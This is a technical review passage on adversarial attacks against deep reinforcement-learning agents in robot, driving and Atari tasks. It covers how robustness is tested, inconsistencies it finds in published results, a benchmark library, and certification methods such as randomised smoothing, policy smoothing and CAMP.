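The clearest evidence about ambiguous states comes from games small enough to solve exactly, because poor training can't explain the losses there. In Kaplowitz and colleagues' short version of Freeway, an attacker reduced the value of the game by about 5%, a small loss, even when the agent had memory and played optimally. Ambiguity is much more serious when the attacker can erase a pedestrian from the image, as SHIFT-O does, because the best action for the false image is then wrong in the true state. In Atari games with a budget of 1/255, there is little sign that reward and robustness must conflict.

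Imperfect optimisation is the most likely explanation whenever a new method raises both the nominal score and the score under the same attacks. On all four robots, BARPO scored higher than ARPO on both measures, and CAR-PPO scored higher than the best rival in the table on both. The pruning results also support this explanation. If an agent can lose a third of its weights, keep its nominal score and withstand attacks better, much of its earlier sensitivity was not helping it earn reward.

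Overestimating the attacker causes a different kind of loss, because the agent gives up reward for protection it seldom needs. In the example with the near and far cars, always keeping speed loses 2 points when nobody attacks and gains 8 under the worst attack, so it is the better choice only if attacks affect more than 20% of decisions. In an extreme case, CARRL's robot ran away from a pedestrian because its assumed attack budget was far too large. Overestimating the attacker is also part of why maximin agents are generally cautious.

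Training against a weaker attacker can help with either of the last two problems, so finding the cause of a higher nominal score requires checking the score against the full-strength attacker. If that score rises too, the original training had failed to find a good policy. If it falls, the agent has given up some protection in exchange for reward. This happened when guidance was added to BARPO on Walker2d, where the nominal score rose from about 4,270 to 4,732 while the worst-case score fell from about 3,470 to 2,699.

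On Hopper, a variant of CAR-PPO with a noisier search reached a worst-case score of 1,990, just over half its nominal score of 3,566. Nobody appears to have calculated the best score any policy could achieve on Hopper under attack, so the remaining gap could come from ambiguous states, poor training or both.

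## How robustness is measured and certified

The worst-case return of a policy π is the minimum of J(π, ν) over every attacker ν within the budget. A test tries only some of these attackers, so, apart from sampling error, the robust score it measures is an upper bound on the worst-case return. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the worst-case return. The true value lies between the two, but most comparisons of defences rely on measured scores alone.

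### What a sound test needs

A perturbation that works on one agent may have little effect on another, so a tester should train a new attacker against the finished defence. The attacker must also account for any processing at test time, which some attacks on CARRL did not do.

The attacker also needs enough training. In the tests by Belaire and colleagues, WocaR scored 4,148 on HalfCheetah under PA-AD but 3,475 under PGD, and 2,387 on Hopper under PA-AD but 1,510 under MAD. An attacker that plans over the whole episode could copy a myopic attack such as PGD or MAD, so with the same budget its best plan would do at least as much damage. PA-AD may have had a smaller budget or too little training, or the scores may come from different set-ups. Whatever the reason, the lowest score is a better estimate of the worst case than the score under the most sophisticated attack.

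In their earlier work on regret, Belaire and colleagues trained the learned attackers for the driving and Atari tasks on only 10,000 frames, compared with about 3 million for the Atari agents, because they considered the attacker's problem simple. They also limited how often these attackers could act, to reduce the rate of "critical failure", which they considered unhelpful for evaluating the methods. This limit keeps the scores from all being very low, but it also reduces the number of critical failures, which a safety test should count.

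The ranking of defences can change with the perturbation budget. In Li and colleagues' RoadRunner tests, CAR-DQN beat RADIAL at a budget of 1/255 and lost to it at 5/255. Testing several budgets is also a way to check the attack. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if the agent's score rises with the budget, the attack is missing more harmful perturbations.

Testing one trained agent over many episodes doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. If training runs differ by a standard deviation of 500 points, the average score of five agents has a standard error of about 220 points, however many episodes each agent plays. Some of the differences between methods in the published tables are smaller than that.

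Taking the lowest score over hundreds of attackers introduces a smaller error in the other direction, because the lowest of many noisy averages is low partly by chance. A tester can remove this error by running the attacker that produced the lowest score again on new episodes.

Finally, a test should report the nominal and robust scores themselves, not just the percentage of reward an agent keeps.

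### The same scores under different attacks

Two papers by Belaire and colleagues, one on regret (2024) and one on counterfactual error (2025), often report identical scores for rival defences but describe the attacks differently. The table gives examples, with the reported spread after each score.

| Agent, task and condition | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| RADIAL, Hopper, PGD | 3,070 ± 31, budget 5/255 | 3,070 ± 31, budget 0.1 |
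| RADIAL, highway-fast | 2.42 ± 1.3, learned attacker | 2.42 ± 1.3, MAD |
| WocaR, Pong | 18.7 ± 0.10, learned attacker | 18.7 ± 0.10, MAD |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah, no attack | 3,993 ± 152 | 5,220 ± 112 |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah, PGD | 3,475 ± 610, budget 5/255 | 3,475 ± 610, budget 0.1 |
| Undefended PPO, Walker2d, no attack | 3,635 ± 12 | 5,002 ± 20 |
| Undefended PPO, Walker2d, PGD | 730 ± 262, budget 5/255 | 730 ± 262, budget 0.1 |

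The 2024 and 2025 papers report the same nine PGD scores and spreads for RADIAL, WocaR and RAD on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even though one attack budget, 0.1, is about five times the other, 5/255. The 2024 paper describes ten runs for each of 50 random seeds, while the 2025 paper describes five trained agents with 50 episodes each. New tests would be unlikely to reproduce the old numbers so exactly, so the later tables probably reuse the earlier results.

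The change from "learned attacker" to "MAD" matters because these are different attacks. In Atari games, for example, the learned attacker moves the whole picture up or down by several pixels, while MAD must keep the change to each pixel within its budget. The 2025 paper calls MAD "reward-based" and describes one of its two types of attack as "reward-minimizing policy adversaries". Both phrases fit the learned attacker better than MAD, whose objective contains no reward, so the label "MAD" may be wrong.

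The main text of the 2025 paper doesn't mention any of these differences, which could strengthen or weaken its conclusions. If only A2B and A3B faced PGD at 0.1, they faced a stronger attack than the other agents, and the results understate their lead. If every agent faced 5/255, the comparison is fair but the stated budget is wrong. In the driving and Atari tasks, the new agents may have faced MAD while the others faced the learned attacker, in which case those scores are not comparable.

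The changed nominal scores affect how much reward WocaR appears to give up. In the 2024 paper, WocaR scored 14% above the undefended PPO agent on Hopper, 26% above it on Walker2d and 28% below it on HalfCheetah. In the 2025 paper, WocaR scored below the undefended agent on all three tasks, by 24%, 8% and 10% respectively. Comparing WocaR's 2024 score on HalfCheetah with the undefended agent's 2025 score gives a loss of 31%, which neither paper supports. Retraining an agent could explain its new nominal score, but its scores under attack should then have changed too.

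### A common library for testing

Shared test code is one remedy for such problems. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduced a library that divides a robustness test into four interchangeable parts: the policy, the attack, the defence and the metric. At each step, the attack alters the observation, the defence processes the altered observation, and the policy acts on the defence's output. The library fixes the random seed of every episode and stores results in a common format, so another laboratory can repeat a test.

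One benchmark trains a DQN, a PPO and a SAC agent on each of two tasks, highway-env and LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft using eight observed numbers. It combines these six agents with four attack settings (none, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential numbers) and eight defence settings. It tests each of the 192 combinations at five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes per budget.

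The main metric is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, divided by the area for the same agent without an attack or a defence. An agent whose return falls in a straight line from 100 to 0 as the budget rises to 0.05 scores 0.5. An agent whose return drops to 50 under the smallest attack and stays there also scores 0.5, so the curve itself is still worth reporting.

Each defence filters observations before they reach an already trained agent. A moving average blends the last three observations, feature squeezing rounds each number to one of 16 levels, outlier clipping limits unusual values, and a detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean. The table shows the metric for four of the combinations of agent and attack.

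| Agent and attack | No filter | Moving average | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

None of the filters was best in every case. The detector did slightly better than no filter for the DQN driving agent but was disastrous on LunarLander. The moving average nearly halved the score of the SAC driving agent, which the attack had not harmed, although the paper's abstract says that temporal smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". Old observations are probably more misleading on a motorway, where the agent usually acts once a second, than in LunarLander, where it acts 50 times a second.

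The PPO agents show why a ratio should be reported with the raw score. On LunarLander, the PPO agent's best average during training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for the DQN agent. Under attack it scored between 1.28 and 1.47 on the main metric, which suggests that the attacks improved its performance. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness, because small perturbations sometimes help a poor policy. The PPO driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every filter, as an agent that ignores its observations would.

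The library's attack is given the policy but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the moving average could push the observation in the same direction for three steps, and the average would not remove the change. The scores for filters are therefore especially loose upper bounds. Even without a filter, the DQN agent on LunarLander did worse under FGSM (0.79) than under ten-step PGD (0.85), so PGD missed perturbations that FGSM could find in a single step. The benchmark does not include SA, RADIAL, WocaR, RAD or A3B agents, so it cannot rank those defences.

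### Certifying one action

The simplest certificate proves that no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action at the current step. The bounds on the network's output used in some regularisation defences can provide such a certificate.

Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee without looking inside the network. The agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to its observation many times, averages the resulting action values, and takes the action with the highest average. A small perturbation only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy observations, so it can't change the averages much. *Certifying Robust Policies*, known as CROP (2022), used this to calculate a certified radius, the size of perturbation below which the action can't change. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, give the radius in this form:

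radius = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose values run from 0 to 20, braking averages 16 and changing lane averages 10. Then p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.5, and with σ = 0.2 the radius is 0.084. If changing lane averages 15 instead, the radius falls to 0.017. These radii measure the perturbation's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the car observes 25 numbers and the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.084 allows a change of only 0.017 in each.

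If every action in an episode has a certificate, an attacker who stays within all the radii can't change the episode. A single uncertified step removes this protection, because the attacker can then steer the agent into states that its normal play never visits. One of CROP's methods handles this by following every action that an attacker could cause. That gives a guarantee on the return, but ten uncertified steps with two possible actions each produce 1,024 branches.

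### Certifying the whole return

Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, avoids the branching by treating the whole episode as one random experiment. The agent plays with noise added to every observation, and the tester records the return of each episode. The attacker has a total budget τ, a limit on the Euclidean norm of all its perturbations combined, and can decide how to distribute it as the episode unfolds.

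Suppose a fraction P of noisy episodes earns at least C when nobody attacks. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's result, as Wang and colleagues present it, guarantees that under attack the fraction is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ).

The most the attacker can do is shift the bell curve by τ, and the shift matters less when the curve is wide. The tester estimates P for several values of C, lowers each estimate to allow for sampling error, and then applies the formula. Adding up the results gives a lower bound on the average return.

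Suppose a driving agent plays 10,000 noisy episodes. It earns a reward of 5 in 10% of them, 15 in 20% and 25 in 70%, an average of 21. At 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 1.4 percentage points. The table shows what can still be guaranteed if the attacker's total budget equals σ.

| Return of at least | Share of noisy episodes | After sampling allowance | Guaranteed under attack |
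|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 98.6% | 88.7% |
| 15 | 90% | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| 25 | 70% | 68.6% | 30.3% |

The first 5 points are guaranteed in 88.7% of episodes, the next 10 in 58.2% and the last 10 in 30.3%. The guaranteed average is therefore 5 × 0.887 + 10 × 0.582 + 10 × 0.303 = 13.3. If the attacker's budget is twice σ, the guaranteed average drops to 5.7.

The guarantee covers the noisy agent's average return, not its return in any single episode or the return of the same agent without the noise. More noise makes the guaranteed return fall more slowly as τ grows, but it also makes the agent play worse, so the guaranteed return starts lower.

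Policy smoothing's guarantees are much weaker than they first appear because the attacker's budget τ covers the whole episode. In the Hopper tests, the attacker could change each of the 11 numbers in an observation by 0.075 at each of up to 1,000 steps. Over a full episode, that perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. For τ to be no larger than σ, the standard deviation of the smoothing noise, σ would have to be about 7.9, while the observations themselves normally vary by about 1. The robot could hardly hop with that much noise, so policy smoothing guarantees little against the attacks used in the defence papers.

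### Training for a larger certified radius

Agents for policy smoothing usually train with the noise they will face during certification. This teaches them to play under noise but doesn't directly make the guarantee larger. Certified-radius-maximising policy training, or CAMP, tries to enlarge the guarantee directly for DQN agents.

Wang and colleagues could not simply put the certified radius of the whole episode into a training loss, because testers find it by trial and error and it has no usable gradient. They instead derive a rougher radius that grows with the agent's average noisy return. They then argue that the agent keeps this return if it keeps choosing the right action at each step, which brings them back to the radius for a single action. That radius grows with the gap between the two highest action values, so CAMP adds the loss

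λ · max(0, η − gap),

where η is the target gap. This resembles the SA-DQN penalty but uses random noise instead of the worst nearby observation.

Adding this loss to ordinary DQN training made the network overestimate action values. CAMP therefore trains two networks. A reference network learns action values in the usual way from noisy observations, and a second network learns to select the same actions while widening the gap between its two highest action values. CAMP widens this gap only where both networks rank those two actions in the same order. The second network's values need not be accurate, because the certificate depends on the agent's actual returns rather than its value estimates.

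CAMP gave a higher certified return than training with noise alone in every test. The largest gain was in cartpole with an agent that sees the last five observations, where CAMP with σ = 0.4 doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller. Training took about twice as long on most tasks. For example, a one-point version of Pong took 28 hours instead of 13 on one graphics card. When agents trained and played without noise, CAMP lowered their return little or not at all. The five-observation cartpole agent scored 195.8 out of 200 with CAMP and 199.5 with ordinary training.

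CAMP may not protect the agent's most exposed states. Over 10,000 cartpole games, Wang and colleagues found that the smallest gap between the two highest action values was 0 for ordinary agents and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents. A gap that small gives almost no protection unless the network's values span a similarly tiny range. CAMP's higher certified return probably comes from wider gaps in more typical states.

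Wang and colleagues also attacked the trained agents with PGD and a stronger automatic version of it. The agents scored higher than their certified returns, as they should. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap: the certificate covers the worst possible attacker, and these attacks start using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the moments when it would lower the agent's score most. An attacker that planned how to use the same total budget would probably bring the measured score closer to the certificate.

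Even the measured scores come from attacks that are small by the standards of the Atari literature. Changing all 7,056 pixels of one frame by one level, on the original scale of 0 to 255, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 84. The largest total budget in these Atari attacks was 89.25, enough to change little more than one frame by that amount. The standard 1/255 attack normally changes every frame of the game.

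### Guarantees for cautious users

An average return can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, replaces the average with the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)],

where β is negative for a user who wants to avoid risk. For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. If a car earns 25 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its average is 22.5. Its utility is 17.5 with β = −0.1 and 11.2 with β = −0.2.

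The certificate again depends on noise. The method first bounds how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy observations. If the absolute sizes of the attacker's changes sum to at most τ, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(τ/2σ) − 1. The method then finds the lowest utility among all distributions of episodes within that distance. This reduces to an optimisation problem with two unknowns, which a standard solver can handle using sampled episodes.

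The bound weakens quickly as the total budget grows. In the LunarLander test, which plots budgets up to 1, σ was 0.05, so a budget of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.68 and a budget of 0.25 gives 0.99. At a distance of 1, the calculation must allow for any outcome the noisy agent can experience, so the certificate is no better than the lowest one.

The derivation also has a gap, because it assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's proof supports this assumption for straight-line budgets by converting any attacker into one that uses its whole budget at the first step. The paper makes the same assumption for its other budgets without a separate proof.

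The paper's third test problem shows why some caution during training raises the guaranteed return. An agent watches a machine wear out and decides when to repair it. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has already failed. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a misleading reading of the wear is less likely to delay the repair until after a failure. An agent that is too cautious repairs so often that the costs lower its guaranteed return. The paper doesn't test any attacks on these agents, so it doesn't show how far their guaranteed returns are below the returns they would get under a strong attack.
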